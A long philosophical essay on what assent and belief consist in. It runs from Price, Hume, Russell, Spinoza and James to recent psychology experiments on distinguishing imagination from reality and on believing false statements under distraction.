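Price tried to describe what assenting is like for the person doing it. Before people assent, at least when they do it reasonably, they wonder, feeling inclined first towards one alternative and then towards another. When they assent, they settle on one alternative and dissent from the rest. Price calls this element *preference*, and it is why English speakers talk of "deciding that" something is so and of "making up their minds". He thinks there is no intermediate option. A driver at a fork can stop for as long as he likes, but if he drives on, he has to take one road or the other.

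The second element is *confidence*, which ranges from suspecting that something is so, through having the opinion that it is, to complete conviction. Newman had said that assent is all or nothing, while Locke thought that it has degrees. According to Price, Newman's claim is true of preference and Locke's is true of confidence. Price also separates the confidence of an assent from its *tenacity*, meaning how well a habit of assenting lasts, since a person may feel certain of something one day and no longer believe it the next.

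If assent involves preference, it can depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose that a woman gives one of three horses a 40 per cent chance of winning a race and each of the others 30 per cent. If she considers which horse will win, she prefers the first. If she considers *whether* that horse will win, she prefers the answer no, to which she gives 60 per cent. Price could reply that she must prefer a proposition to its denial, but then many of the suspicions at the bottom of his scale would no longer count as assent.

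The other difficulty is that people prefer alternatives for many reasons. A novelist deciding whether to put a mouse or a burglar in the bathroom may weigh them up for a week, then choose the mouse and reject the burglar with great confidence, without coming to believe anything about a bathroom. Price must mean that a believer prefers one alternative *as the true one*, but taking an alternative to be the true one is what he set out to explain. His account is better as a description of how reasonable people form opinions than as an analysis of the difference between a belief and a mere thought.

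It also leaves out much of what people ordinarily call belief. Price admits that people often accept things without having any alternative in mind, as when someone sees transparent liquid in a bath and takes it for water. He concludes that such a person does not, strictly speaking, assent.

### Life without assent

If the Stoics were right that action depends on assent, someone who never assented to anything could not live for long. Their opponents, the ancient sceptics, recommended suspending judgment about everything, and critics asked how they stayed alive. In one story, a sceptic's friends follow him around to keep him away from cliffs and passing carts. Price tells it about Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, but the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius tells it about the earlier sceptic Pyrrho, and reports that Pyrrho lived to nearly ninety.

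Plutarch preserves a better version of the challenge. When a man who suspends judgment wants a bath, why doesn't he go to a mountain instead? The sceptics answered that the bath appears to him to be a bath and the mountain doesn't. They accepted that people have impressions and impulses, but denied that anything has to come between them. Carneades added that some impressions are more persuasive than others and that people can test them. For example, a man who sees a coil on the floor of a dark room may jump over it, then come back and prod it with a stick to find out whether it is a snake or a rope.

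Sextus Empiricus, who wrote in the second or third century AD, described a whole life lived this way. The sceptic eats when he is hungry, follows local customs and practises a trade. He agrees that honey appears sweet to him but has no opinion on whether it really is.

Myles Burnyeat, in *Can the Sceptic Live His Scepticism?* (1980), takes Sextus to mean that the sceptic has no beliefs at all, because believing something means accepting it as true, and the sceptic accepts only that things appear to him in certain ways. Burnyeat thinks this makes sense when honey tastes sweet to the sceptic, since a thing can taste or look a certain way to someone who has no view about how it is. But the sceptic also says it appears to him that every argument has an equally strong argument against it. He has concluded this after examining many arguments, rather than tasting or seeing it, and Burnyeat can find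 no difference between this appearing true to the sceptic and his believing it. Burnyeat therefore concludes that the sceptic cannot live his scepticism.

Michael Frede thought that Sextus left the sceptic with plenty of ordinary beliefs. In *The Skeptic's Two Kinds of Assent and the Question of the Possibility of Knowledge* (1984), he distinguishes *having a view* from *taking a position*. A person can come to have a view, such as that this is the bath, simply by going along with how things strike him. Taking a position involves claiming that the view is true and that there are good reasons for holding it. On Frede's reading, the sceptic has views like everyone else but avoids taking positions.

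Frede's distinction fits the man who wants a bath, whether Frede or Burnyeat is right about Sextus. The man undresses and gets in, and he would be astonished to find himself on a mountainside. It is hard to say what more he would have to do to believe that it was a bath, except explicitly endorse the thought, which most people never do when they have a bath. If he does believe it, an *explicit* act of assent isn't necessary for belief. Burnyeat would say that the man is only following an appearance. But then appearances would have nearly all the features that people expect of beliefs, and Burnyeat would have to explain what they lack.

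### Can people assent at will?

Descartes's theory seems to imply that people can choose what to believe. In the Gifford Lectures, Price imagines a man looking through a window into a burning room. The man wants to save a valuable painting, and believing that the room was comfortably cool would help him, but he can't believe it because he can see the furniture blazing. People do have some control over what they attend to, however. An undergraduate returns late to Oxford and says that he fell asleep on the train and woke up in Bristol. His tutor can't believe it at first, but then reflects that the young man usually tells the truth and that his performance in the college play showed he was a poor actor. After a while, the tutor finds that he believes the story.

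Withholding assent is also harder than Descartes supposed, though not impossible. Hume claimed that belief doesn't depend on the will, yet he argued himself into doubting things he said nobody could help believing. He got his beliefs back by dining with friends and playing backgammon. Price mentions people whose mental illness leaves them seriously unsure whether anyone else is conscious. Their cases show that human beings can lack beliefs that almost everyone has, but they are weak evidence for Descartes's theory because these people don't choose their doubts.

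An act can belong to a person without being a free choice in Descartes's sense. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus compared assent to a cylinder pushed down a slope. The push starts it moving, but it rolls because it is round. Similarly, an impression prompts a person to respond, but whether he assents depends on his character. This view explains why people hold one another responsible for their beliefs, but it gives up the idea that the man at the window could have believed something else by trying.

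L. Jonathan Cohen proposed a cleaner solution in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), which distinguishes believing a proposition from accepting it. He defined *belief* as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers the matter, and thought that people can't produce it at will. To *accept* a proposition is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, which people can do at will. A lawyer may accept, for professional purposes, that her client is innocent, and build the defence on it, while still feeling that he is guilty. Similarly, Descartes thought that someone could suspend judgment about whether walls are hard and still decide to act as if they were.

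Michael Bratman gave more everyday cases in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992). Someone planning a building project has only a rough range of estimates for its cost. Running out of money halfway would be a disaster, so when planning he takes it for granted that the cost will be at the top of the range. He doesn't believe this, and if someone offered him a bet on the final cost, he would go by his best guess. In another case, a man is equally confident that his chair and his long ladder are in good order. He takes this for granted about the chair and sits down, but he checks the ladder before climbing it because being wrong about the ladder would be worse.

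In the Gifford Lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, Price recalls Frank Ramsey's idea that coming to believe a proposition is adding it to one's stock of premises. These examples are a problem for that idea, since the lawyer and the builder both use premises they don't believe. A follower of Ramsey can answer that they do so only for one purpose, whereas people rely on what they believe in everything they do. The ladder example suggests that this answer is too strong, since the man believes the ladder is sound and still won't rely on it at a height.

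Cohen's distinction also divides what Descartes had treated as one act. Acceptance has the features that made assent look like an act of will, because people can accept a claim at a particular moment and for a reason, but they can do so without believing it. Belief, as Cohen defines it, is a disposition to have a certain feeling, and people mostly find themselves with that disposition. If he is right, the theory that belief requires a deliberate act was describing acceptance.

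## Is assent itself a feeling?

David Hume anticipated Cohen's definition of belief as a disposition to feel that something is true. Hume thought that assent itself is a feeling. If he was right, a stream of experience might cross the commitment gap by itself. Feelings are qualia, so the stream could contain a feeling of assent along with the images or sensations that represent the mouse, and the whole might be a belief.

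In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume considers two people who hear that Julius Caesar died in his bed. One believes it and the other doesn't, though both understand the claim and form the same ideas. Hume denied that the believer has an extra idea, partly because people can't believe whatever they like. He also argued that the extra idea could only be the idea of existence, and he thought there was no such separate idea. For Hume, thinking of God is the same as thinking of God as existing. He concluded that the two people conceive the same idea in different *manners*. The idea feels different to the believer, and Hume tried to convey the difference by calling it more forceful, vivacious, solid, firm or steady.

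In the first of Hume's two illustrations, one person reads a book as a romance and another reads it as true history. They have the same ideas, but according to Hume the second reader conceives the events in a livelier way and enters more deeply into the characters' concerns. Many novel readers would report the opposite. In the Gifford Lecture *Hume's Analysis of Belief*, Price attributes the example to Hume's being a historian and a tough-minded Lowland Scot, and suggests that a reader who is more deeply moved by the romance may half-believe it. But that suggestion assumes that liveliness is a sign of belief, which is the point in dispute.

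The second illustration is better. A man describes a past incident to a friend, who understands every word but can't remember the incident. Then some small detail brings it all back, and the friend assents to the ideas he already had in mind. Those ideas clearly feel different to him now. It is harder to say whether *only* the feeling has changed, since people who suddenly remember an incident usually also recall things that nobody mentioned.

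### Vivid images and lively ideas

Hume comes very close to saying that a sequence of sensory experiences can be a belief. He wrote that the belief that attends memory and the senses is "nothing but the vivacity of those perceptions they present". On this view, someone who sees a fire needs no act of assent, because the strength of the experience already amounts to believing that the fire is there.

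Belief in things people don't perceive gets its strength from things they do perceive. When someone who has always found flames hot sees a flame across the room, some of the liveliness of the sight passes to the idea of heat. A person at a basement window who sees a pair of legs walk past believes that a whole man is there. The idea of the man is so lively that the person would probably claim to have seen him.

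The mechanism doesn't cover every belief. Price points out that people with no water in front of them still believe that water expands when it freezes. He also imagines a scholar who decides, after half a lifetime of study, that Homer existed. The scholar is looking at a wastepaper basket and listening to a pigeon at the time, and neither has anything to do with his belief. These cases refute Hume's account of where the feeling comes from, but the scholar may still have the feeling.

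Price also warns against taking Hume's "lively idea" to be a vivid image. Hume used "idea" for images, concepts and propositions, and it makes no sense to believe an image. He presumably knew that people can have vivid images without believing anything, and can believe things without vivid images. If he had meant vivid images, he could easily have explained himself, but he admitted that he couldn't explain the feeling perfectly and said that its proper name was simply "belief".

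Thoughts can also become more vivid without becoming beliefs. Kriegel describes someone who calmly entertains a proposition about constitutional rights, takes a sip of espresso and then entertains it with much greater clarity. The thought is now more intense, but the person still takes no view on whether it is true.

Miyazono (2024), in *Hume and the Cognitive Phenomenology of Belief*, points out that the main text of the *Treatise* describes belief in terms of force and vivacity, which Hume also uses to distinguish sensations from ideas. In the Appendix, Hume called it an "error" to have said that two ideas of the same object can differ only in force and vivacity, and wrote instead of a different *feeling*. Miyazono takes this to be a distinctively cognitive feeling, unlike anything in the senses or in sensory imagery. Other readers think Hume was describing what beliefs do. His words "firm"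 and "solid", which literally describe how a thing resists pressure, support this reading, as does his claim that belief makes ideas the governing principles of people's actions.

A purely sensory stream could be a belief only if Hume's first account is right. If the feeling of assent is cognitive, a belief might still consist of qualia, but some of them would not be sensory. If Hume's words describe the effects of believing, no quale of any kind makes a thought a belief.

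### Russell's feeling of assent

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell tried to build beliefs almost entirely out of sensory materials. Someone might believe, in images and without words, that it will rain. The content of the belief consists of images of how rain looks, how wetness feels and how the drops sound. The same images could occur in a memory that it was raining, or in *bare assent* to the proposition that rain occurs, without reference to time. Russell thought a different belief-feeling accompanies the images in each case. He took each feeling to be a complex of sensations, though he admitted he couldn't say which ones.

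Russell added that the feeling has to stand in a particular relation to the images, because a person can remember one thing while merely considering another. If the feeling of remembering applied to everything in the mind at the time, the person would remember both. This is a problem for the view that a bare sequence of qualia can be a belief. Suppose that a stream contains an image of a mouse, an image of a burglar and a feeling of assent. Nothing in that list determines whether the person believes in the mouse or the burglar. The order doesn't determine it either, since someone may be assenting to the first thought just as the second comes to mind. Russell said that the relation makes the difference, but he didn't explain what it was.

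Russell had some evidence that the feeling can occur on its own. William James had reported that nitrous oxide can fill people with conviction while they are unable to say what they are convinced of. Russell suggested that in such cases the feeling occurs without its usual content, and that people then look for something to attach it to. If so, the feeling can't be enough for belief, because a person who is convinced of nothing in particular doesn't yet believe anything.

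Russell also described a case that causes trouble for his theory. Someone drinks tea without milk from a glass, thinking it is beer. The drinker's shock shows that they expected beer. Russell calls this expectation a belief, and says that most beliefs are unconscious in the same way, because people have never told themselves that they have them. But if a feeling of expectation is what makes something an expectation, the drinker must have had that feeling without noticing it.

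Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, raises a dilemma for theories that treat assent as a feeling. If the feeling is a sensation, it has causes, but nobody can have *grounds* for it, whereas a good detective has grounds for believing that the butler did it. If it is instead a feeling like conviction, people can have reasons for it, but it isn't a separate item that someone could attach first to one thought and then to another, because being convinced of one thing and being convinced of another are different feelings. It also can't be used to explain belief, since nobody can feel convinced of something without believing it.

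Russell has no good answer to the first part, because he thought the feeling consisted of sensations. The second part is less damaging to Hume, who never claimed to define the feeling in independent terms. But it is hard to look for a feeling that nobody can identify except as the feeling of believing.

### Feeling that something is true

Cohen was more specific about how belief feels, comparing feeling it *true* that something is so with feeling it *good* that it is so. Kriegel uses these two feelings to explain how belief differs from desire, and thinks merely entertaining a thought involves neither.

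Kriegel also argues that there must be such feelings. Many philosophers define each attitude by its causal connections with the others. If the connections of belief happened to mirror those of desire, these definitions would not distinguish the two. So people must know at least some attitudes directly, and he thinks that they can know only felt qualities in that way. The argument works only if the connections could be symmetrical. They don't seem to be, since seeing rain makes people believe that it is raining but doesn't generally make them want it to rain.

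Other evidence comes from inner speech. Gregory argued in *The Feeling of Sincerity* (2018) that making a sincere assertion, aloud or silently, feels a certain way. This is plausible for someone who says "There's a mouse in there!" and means it. If so, a believer and an actor would have different experiences even if they heard the same words in their heads. But people believe far more than they ever assert, so sincere assertion might have a feel even if most believing has none.

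In *Belief, Inner Assent, and Cognitive Phenomenology* (2023), Alan Steinberg and Jesse Steinberg argue that inner assent is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. They also doubt that assenting, affirming, accepting and agreeing each have a feel by which people could identify them.

They also deny that the best-known argument for cognitive feelings extends to belief. In that argument, two people hear the same sentence and have the same sensory experience, but only one of them understands it, so understanding must add something to the experience. Steinberg and Steinberg think that reading a sentence one believes is importantly different. Two people may both understand the sentence "The Danube flows through ten countries", though one learned this at school and the other has no idea whether it is true. The first may find the sentence familiar, and the second may be curious about it. Apart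 from the familiarity and the curiosity, it isn't obvious that any feeling of *truth* remains. A defender can insist that it does, but the contrast between these two people is much less striking than the one between understanding a language and hearing noise.

### Belief without the feeling

Cohen requires only a *disposition* to feel that a proposition is true, so standing beliefs don't show that felt assent is unnecessary. A counterexample has to involve someone who considers a proposition and believes it but has no feeling that it is true.

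Price describes a traveller who flies home and finds it quite difficult to believe that only yesterday she was in Rome, although she clearly remembers being there. He takes this to show that a contrast with one's present surroundings can weaken belief, as Hume's theory predicts. But suppose a friend asks her where she was yesterday. She says "Rome" without hesitating, and she would be amazed to find no Italian receipts in her bag. She seems to believe it as firmly as she believes anything about yesterday, even though she lacks the feeling.

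A defender could say that she does feel assent, and that the strangeness of being home so soon masks it. That may be right, but then people can fail to find the feeling even when they look for it. The other reply, that she only half-believes she was in Rome, is hard to reconcile with everything else she says and expects.

### The feeling without belief

Eric Schwitzgebel opens *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* with three claims he cares about believing, one of which is that women and men are equally intelligent. When he reflects on them, he feels sincere inner assent. Someone else could have the same feeling but regularly be surprised when a woman makes a clever remark, and seldom ask women for advice on difficult problems. It is at least doubtful that this person fully believes what he assents to.

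The case shows that a moment of felt assent doesn't guarantee a standing belief. It is weaker evidence against a theory of *occurrent* belief, because the man may really take the claim to be true while he is thinking about it, then go back to his old habits. A stream of experience could only be an occurrent belief, so the case doesn't settle whether adding a feeling of assent could make such a stream a belief.

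A closer test is the case of a woman who has locked her front door and clearly remembers doing it. On the way to the station she has a strong feeling that the door is unlocked. She tells her companion that it is locked and that the feeling is silly, and she keeps walking. She seems to have the feeling while believing the opposite. If she turned back to check, the case would be less clear, because she would be acting as if the door might be unlocked. This suggests that what she says and does next affects whether people count the feeling as a belief. A defender of Cohen might call her feeling anxiety rather than a feeling of truth, but she experiences it as a feeling *that the door is unlocked*.

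People can also imagine conviction. A novelist may imagine both the mouse and how it would feel to be sure it was there. This problem resembles the regress argument, in which any thought meant to produce belief could itself be merely entertained. But imagining a feeling usually isn't having it. Someone who imagines a toothache isn't in pain, and the novelist can represent a character's conviction without feeling convinced.

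An actor is a harder case, since some actors work themselves into real feelings. If an actor could produce the feeling of conviction while knowing that there was no mouse on the stage, the feeling would not be enough for belief. Hacker would deny that this is possible, because he thinks that nobody can feel convinced of something without believing it. He may be right about the words "feel convinced". But then those words already attribute a belief, and the actor and the believer share whatever feeling remains apart from that belief.

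### How people tell imagination from reality

Hume's claim about vivacity is easier to test than a claim about a feeling of assent, because psychologists can control how strong a visual signal is. In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain place on a wall, and secretly projected pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed that the pictures were real. They said they would have thought the object was real if they hadn't known they were imagining it.

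Later psychologists found the effect less and less often, and eventually found the reverse. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) suggest that one reason is that once people realise a real picture may appear, they start looking for it, which spoils every later trial. So Dijkstra and Fleming designed an experiment in which each person had only one trial that counted. *How our brain distinguishes imagination and reality* (2023) describes it as a modern version of Perky's experiment.

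Participants watched flickering visual noise on their own computers and imagined a *grating*, a pattern of parallel stripes, tilted left or right. After each trial they rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, a real grating gradually appeared in the noise until it was just visible. Its stripes matched the imagined tilt for some participants and were at right angles to it for others. The researchers then asked whether there had really been a grating on the screen.

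Dijkstra and Fleming found that people were more likely to call the grating real when its tilt matched the one they were imagining. Among the 272 people they analysed, 41 per cent of those who imagined the same tilt said that the grating was real, compared with 25 per cent of those who imagined a different one. If people kept imagination and perception separate, the tilt shouldn't have mattered. If they discounted whatever they were trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, a matching tilt should have made them *less* likely to call the grating real. In the matching group, those who called it real had also rated their imagery as more vivid, at 3.12 on average against 2.16 for those who didn't.

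Some participants might have rated the real grating by mistake, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 339 people and no grating. Those who wrongly said there had been one rated their imagery's vividness at 2.8 on average, against 2.29 for the rest. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain adds imagined and external signals together and treats the total as real if it passes a *reality threshold*. Their model reproduced these results. They excluded about a third of the 400 people they recruited for the first experiment, mostly because those people couldn't reliably tell the two tilts apart, so the percentages don't show how often people in general make such mistakes.

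The same researchers also reanalysed brain scans of 35 people. Three areas towards the front of the brain responded both to how vivid an imagined picture was and to how visible a real one was. A computer program trained to tell high from low strength in one case could also do so in the other, but with an accuracy of only 52 or 53 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

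A later study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, looked for the combined signal itself. Dijkstra and colleagues scanned people who were imagining a grating and deciding whether one was really on the screen. There was one on half the trials, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area near the temples, predicted on each trial whether someone would say that a grating was real, even when it was only imagined. Areas further forward, including the anterior insula, seemed to turn this graded activity into a yes-or-no judgment. The researchers haven't yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what people judge to be real, so its activity might accompany the judgment without producing it.

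### Judging that something is real

Dijkstra (2021), in *The Fine Line Between Reality and Imaginary*, presented an earlier study as showing that Hume was right about how hard it can be to tell reality from imagination. The experiments support part of Hume's theory, since the strength of an experience affects whether people take it to come from the world. But taking an experience to come from the world isn't the same as believing what it represents. Someone at work who pictures her kitchen, with the window to the left of the door, knows that she is only picturing it, but she also believes that the window is to the left of the door. Her image is far too weak to cross any reality threshold, and this doesn't weaken her belief.

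Experiences can also seem real to people who don't believe them. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, mention lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming while the dream still feels real, and people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have hallucinations after losing some of their sight and generally know that what they see isn't there. If belief were nothing but vivacity, these people would have to believe in what they see. (Familiar visual illusions raise the same problem.)

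In their own experiments, with 102 and then 111 people, Dijkstra and colleagues found much less insight. Imagining a grating made participants more likely to report one, and their confidence shifted along with their answers, as if they didn't know that imagining was affecting them. When asked at the end how imagining had influenced them, participants did show some awareness of the effect, but this was unrelated to their confidence ratings on individual trials. So a person can have a correct general view of their own imagination without it affecting what they judge at the time.

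The judgment of reality doesn't depend on strength alone, either. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's participants may have attributed what they saw to imagination because they could think of no other explanation, at a time when people rarely saw projected pictures. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagined a pink elephant extremely vividly would probably still not think it was real, because pink elephants don't exist. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine, for *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023), that an imaginary white horse in the street would seem just as unreal to him as an imaginary unicorn, so knowing that unicorns don't exist hardly matters. But one would expect the two to seem equally unreal when both images are faint.

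Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, now treat vividness as one piece of evidence among several. Another is whether the person is controlling the experience, though images sometimes come to mind unbidden, and people also control what they attend to when they are really seeing. Since neither sign separates imagination from perception in every case, they propose a flexible process that weighs the signs together. If that process also takes account of what is likely, as Dijkstra expects, then a person's existing beliefs about elephants help keep her from believing in the elephant, and the vividness of the image can't supply those beliefs.

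## Does the mind believe whatever it is shown unless something stops it?

According to Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677), someone who knew nothing about elephants and was shown an image of a pink one would believe in it, because they would have no reason to doubt it. Spinoza held that having an idea already involves affirming something, so the mind does not add assent as a separate step. People withhold assent only when another idea stops them. If he was right, nothing more is needed to close the commitment gap, because any stream of experience that represented something would be a belief unless something else in the mind prevented it.

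Spinoza's example is a child who imagines a winged horse and has nothing else in mind. He says that perceiving a winged horse is just affirming wings of a horse. Since nothing else the child perceives rules the horse out, the child regards it as present and can't doubt that it exists. An adult can have the same idea without believing in the horse, but only because they also have an idea that rules it out, or see that the idea of a winged horse is inadequate. Descartes had treated suspending judgment as a free act, but Spinoza thought it was another perception, that of noticing that one doesn't know enough. He pointed out that nobody can decide, while dreaming, to stop believing in what they see, although people do sometimes dream that they are dreaming.

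Spinoza's example of the child conflates affirming that the horse has wings with affirming that it exists. A reader of Greek myths will affirm that Pegasus had wings without affirming that he existed. To move from the wings to the horse's existence, Spinoza relies on his earlier proposition that people regard what they imagine as present until something excludes it, so the example illustrates his view but doesn't prove it.

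Spinoza's proof uses a triangle. Nobody can affirm that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles without having the idea of a triangle. Spinoza claims that nobody can have the idea without the affirmation either. He says he chose this affirmation at random, so the result applies to all affirmations. The example is unusually favourable, though, because the angles of a triangle couldn't add up to anything else. But someone can have the idea of a mouse without affirming that the mouse is in the bathroom.

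Spinoza also wouldn't have counted a series of images as a belief. He complained that people look on ideas as "mute pictures on a panel" and so fail to notice that having an idea involves affirming something. He thought images and words were motions in the body, whereas ideas were thoughts. His theory therefore closes the commitment gap only for ideas, and doesn't explain how a series of images could cross the content gap.

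### A mind with one candle

In *The Principles of Psychology*, James adapted Spinoza's example by removing all the child's other experiences. He imagined a blank new-born mind whose first and only experience is a hallucination of a lighted candle against a dark background. He said it makes no difference whether the image is faint or vivid, and asked whether this mind would believe in the candle.

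James thought that a new-born mind whose only experience was of a candle couldn't help believing the candle was real. Onlookers who call the candle unreal mean that it has no place in the world of other things they know about. The new-born mind knows of nothing else, so it has no reason to suspect the candle is unreal. James concluded that people believe in any object that nothing contradicts, and that disbelief begins only when two thoughts about the same thing conflict. Someone who dreams of a winged horse has no such conflict. But if she takes the horse to be her old mare Maggie, standing in the stall, the wings contradict what she knows about Maggie, and she stops believing in them.

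This theory differs from Hume's, at least for the first moment. The mind believes in the candle even if it isn't lively, because there is no other candidate for belief. Liveliness begins to matter once there are several candidates, and James thought that even then people believe as much as they can: "We would believe everything if we only could."

James's argument shows that this mind can't doubt the candle. But a camera pointed at a candle can't doubt it either, and nobody concludes that the camera believes in it. His explanation of why the mind can't doubt the candle also makes it harder to see how it could believe in it. If doubting the candle means suspecting that it has no place in the wider world, then believing in it should mean taking it to have one, and this mind has no idea of a wider world. Like Condillac's statue, which as far as it can tell *is* the smell of a rose, it can't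 take the candle to be there rather than merely seem to be there.

In a long note at the end of the chapter, James suggests a less demanding notion of belief, on which belief and attention are the same fact and whatever a person attends to is real for the moment. The candle fills the new-born mind's attention, so on this definition the mind believes in it. The definition also applies to someone absorbed in *Ivanhoe*, and James accepts that the world of the novel is that reader's reality while the absorption lasts. But even the most absorbed reader doesn't try to warn the characters, so the reader's state seems to differ from belief. James himself insists on such a difference at the start of the chapter, where he agrees with Brentano that thinking of an object is distinct from believing in it.

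The two halves of the chapter are consistent if the difference between believing something and merely having it in mind appears only when a mind has more than one idea. The candle mind would then be in a state that comes before this difference. Suppose its second experience is of a hand passing through the place where the candle seemed to be and feeling nothing. If it had believed there was a candle there, it would now have a belief to give up, but if it had only had an image, it would just have had two experiences in a row. Nothing about how the first experience felt determines which of these is the case.

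Alexander Bain, whom James quotes, imagined an animal born on a summer morning. It takes the daylight for granted and sets to work without misgivings. If the work needs several hours of light, the animal will start it just as readily in the evening. Bain says that its state is practically one of unbounded confidence, although it doesn't yet understand what confidence is. He called this *primitive credulity*, and held that people begin by believing everything and learn not to by being thwarted. He thought that ten successes without a failure convince people more than fifty successes and one failure.

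Bain's animal is much easier to accept as a believer than James's mind with the candle, because the animal acts on the daylight and gets into trouble when darkness falls. But that is a reason to think its belief consists in what it is ready to do, and James's mind isn't ready to do anything.

### Mistaking a stranger for a friend

The Victorian essayist Walter Bagehot thought that children believe everything at first and that adults do so again in their dreams. The Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson described something similar in a waking adult. In Price's retelling in the Gifford Lectures, a man walking down the street sees someone ahead who is tall and rather stout, with reddish hair, a dark blue overcoat and a slightly rolling gait. He takes him for his friend Tom, hurries up and, in the version told at Oxford, slaps him on the back, but the man is a stranger.

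Cook Wilson called the back-slapper's state *being under an impression that* something is so. Price found that it had neither of the two elements of assent. There was no preference, because the man never thought of an alternative to its being Tom. More surprisingly, there was no confidence either. Confidence has degrees, and the man simply had no doubts. (Spinoza made the same distinction about the child with the winged horse. The child can't doubt that the horse exists, but isn't certain of it, because certainty is more than a lack of doubt.)

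Even so, the man did more than entertain the thought that this was Tom. The coat, the hair and the walk explain why he thought of Tom and not somebody else, but not why he accepted the thought instead of leaving it open. His shock is further evidence that he accepted it. People who hold an opinion know they may be wrong, so they are merely surprised if they turn out to be, whereas this man was completely unprepared.

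Price's analysis of assent leaves out this kind of acceptance, so he explained it by primitive credulity, the tendency to accept any thought that comes to mind unless something holds the tendency in check. On this view, suspending judgment is a skill that people learn painfully and lose again when they are tired, ill, frightened or angry. The man who took a stranger for Tom had briefly slipped back into primitive credulity.

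Price's version explains why such mistakes are common, but not what it is to accept a thought. It also differs from Spinoza's theory. For Spinoza, having a thought and accepting it are the same thing, so a stream of experience might itself be a belief. For Price, having the thought normally leads to accepting it. Acceptance is still a further step, even if the person makes no effort and notices nothing, so a stream of experience would at most cause a belief.

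Price also suspected that Cook Wilson made the contrast with reasonable belief too sharp. Someone who guesses how far away a hill is may try several distances until one feels right. That person has a preference and some confidence, as in ordinary assent, but can't cite any of the past experiences behind the estimate.

### Twyrins, smiles and robberies

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) found a way to test Spinoza's theory of belief against Descartes's. They compared the mind to a library of mostly nonfiction with a few novels. One librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, and knows that a book without a tag hasn't been checked. Another saves effort by tagging only the fiction, and so takes any new novel for nonfiction until somebody reads and tags it. On Spinoza's theory, people are like the second librarian and mark only the ideas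 they have rejected. If something distracts them just as they learn that a claim is false, they should treat it as true, but distraction shouldn't make them treat true claims as false.

In the first experiment, 35 students read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly taught them Hopi words. The words were actually nonsense, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. After each sentence there was a pause, and then usually the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

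The students correctly identified sentences marked true about as often with the interrupting tone (58 per cent) as without it (55 per cent). For sentences marked false, the tone reduced correct identifications from 55 to 35 per cent. When the students misidentified sentences they had never seen, they more often called them false than true, so they hadn't simply been guessing "true" when unsure.

The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, since each student saw only two interrupted false sentences. The most important change was the rise from 21 to 33 per cent in how often students called a false sentence true. If interruption had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen, which is more often than psychologists normally allow.

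In a second experiment, twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending. Interruption again affected only the false cases. Correct answers about the pretenders fell from 65 to 35 per cent, while those about the happy men went from 60 to 65. Gilbert and colleagues sometimes told the women that a smile was false *before* they saw it, but the warning didn't help. They took this as a sign that people can't choose to start from disbelief. But they had usable data from only 18 women, each of whom saw just one interrupted smile after a warning, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

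In a third experiment, students learned about an imaginary animal called a glark and later speed-read false statements about it. Merely reading a statement made them more likely to judge it true afterwards.

People might remember a sentence as true without using it in their thinking. *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993) reports experiments that partly address this possibility. In one, as Marsh and Yang (2017) describe it, participants played the role of judge and read reports of robberies, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime more serious in one report, for instance by giving the robber a gun, and less serious in another. Half the participants also had to watch a row of digits and press a button whenever they saw a 5.

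Readers who could concentrate recommended about 7 years in prison when the falsehoods made the crime sound worse and about 6 when they made it sound milder. Distracted readers recommended about 11 years and just under 6 in the same two cases. The falsehoods also affected how dangerous the distracted readers thought the robber was, how much they liked him and how far they thought counselling would help him. These readers had evidently drawn conclusions from statements that the experimenters had labelled false.

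In both sets of experiments, however, people answered only after they finished reading. A distracted reader may remember that the robber had a gun but forget what colour the words were. Since most of what people read in a crime report is true, that reader has some reason to believe in the gun when answering, whether or not they believed in it while reading the red letters. The results are good evidence that people forget that a statement is false more easily than they forget the statement itself. Spinoza's claim, though, was about the moment of understanding. In the first experiment, each sentence stayed on the screen for eight seconds and at least two more passed before the verdict appeared, so that moment had long passed when the tone sounded.

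### Believing as a reflex

Mandelbaum (2014) draws the strongest conclusion from these experiments in *Thinking is Believing*. He argues that the human mind is built so that people immediately believe every proposition they think of. On his view, believing is as passive as a reflex, while rejecting a belief takes effort and can only come afterwards. Even then, the original belief may survive in a weaker form alongside its opposite, so people believe many contradictions.

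Some of his best evidence comes from people who knew in advance that they would receive false information. Experimenters told participants that they would get bogus feedback on how well they could pick out the real suicide note from each of several pairs. The participants still judged their own ability by that feedback. A rule of thumb such as "trust what you are told" would explain the twyrin results as well as a reflex does, but people can usually drop a rule of thumb when they learn that it doesn't apply.

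Mandelbaum also uses his theory to explain *anchoring*, the effect of an arbitrary number on people's estimates. People who first consider whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9 guess that he died at about 50, and those who start from the age of 140 guess 67. (He was 78.) Mandelbaum thinks that they briefly believe Gandhi died at the age they are asked about. This is hard to accept, since it means that some of them believe, if only for a moment, that a man lived to 140. The question about 140 could instead bring to mind facts that fit with old age, without anyone believing that figure.

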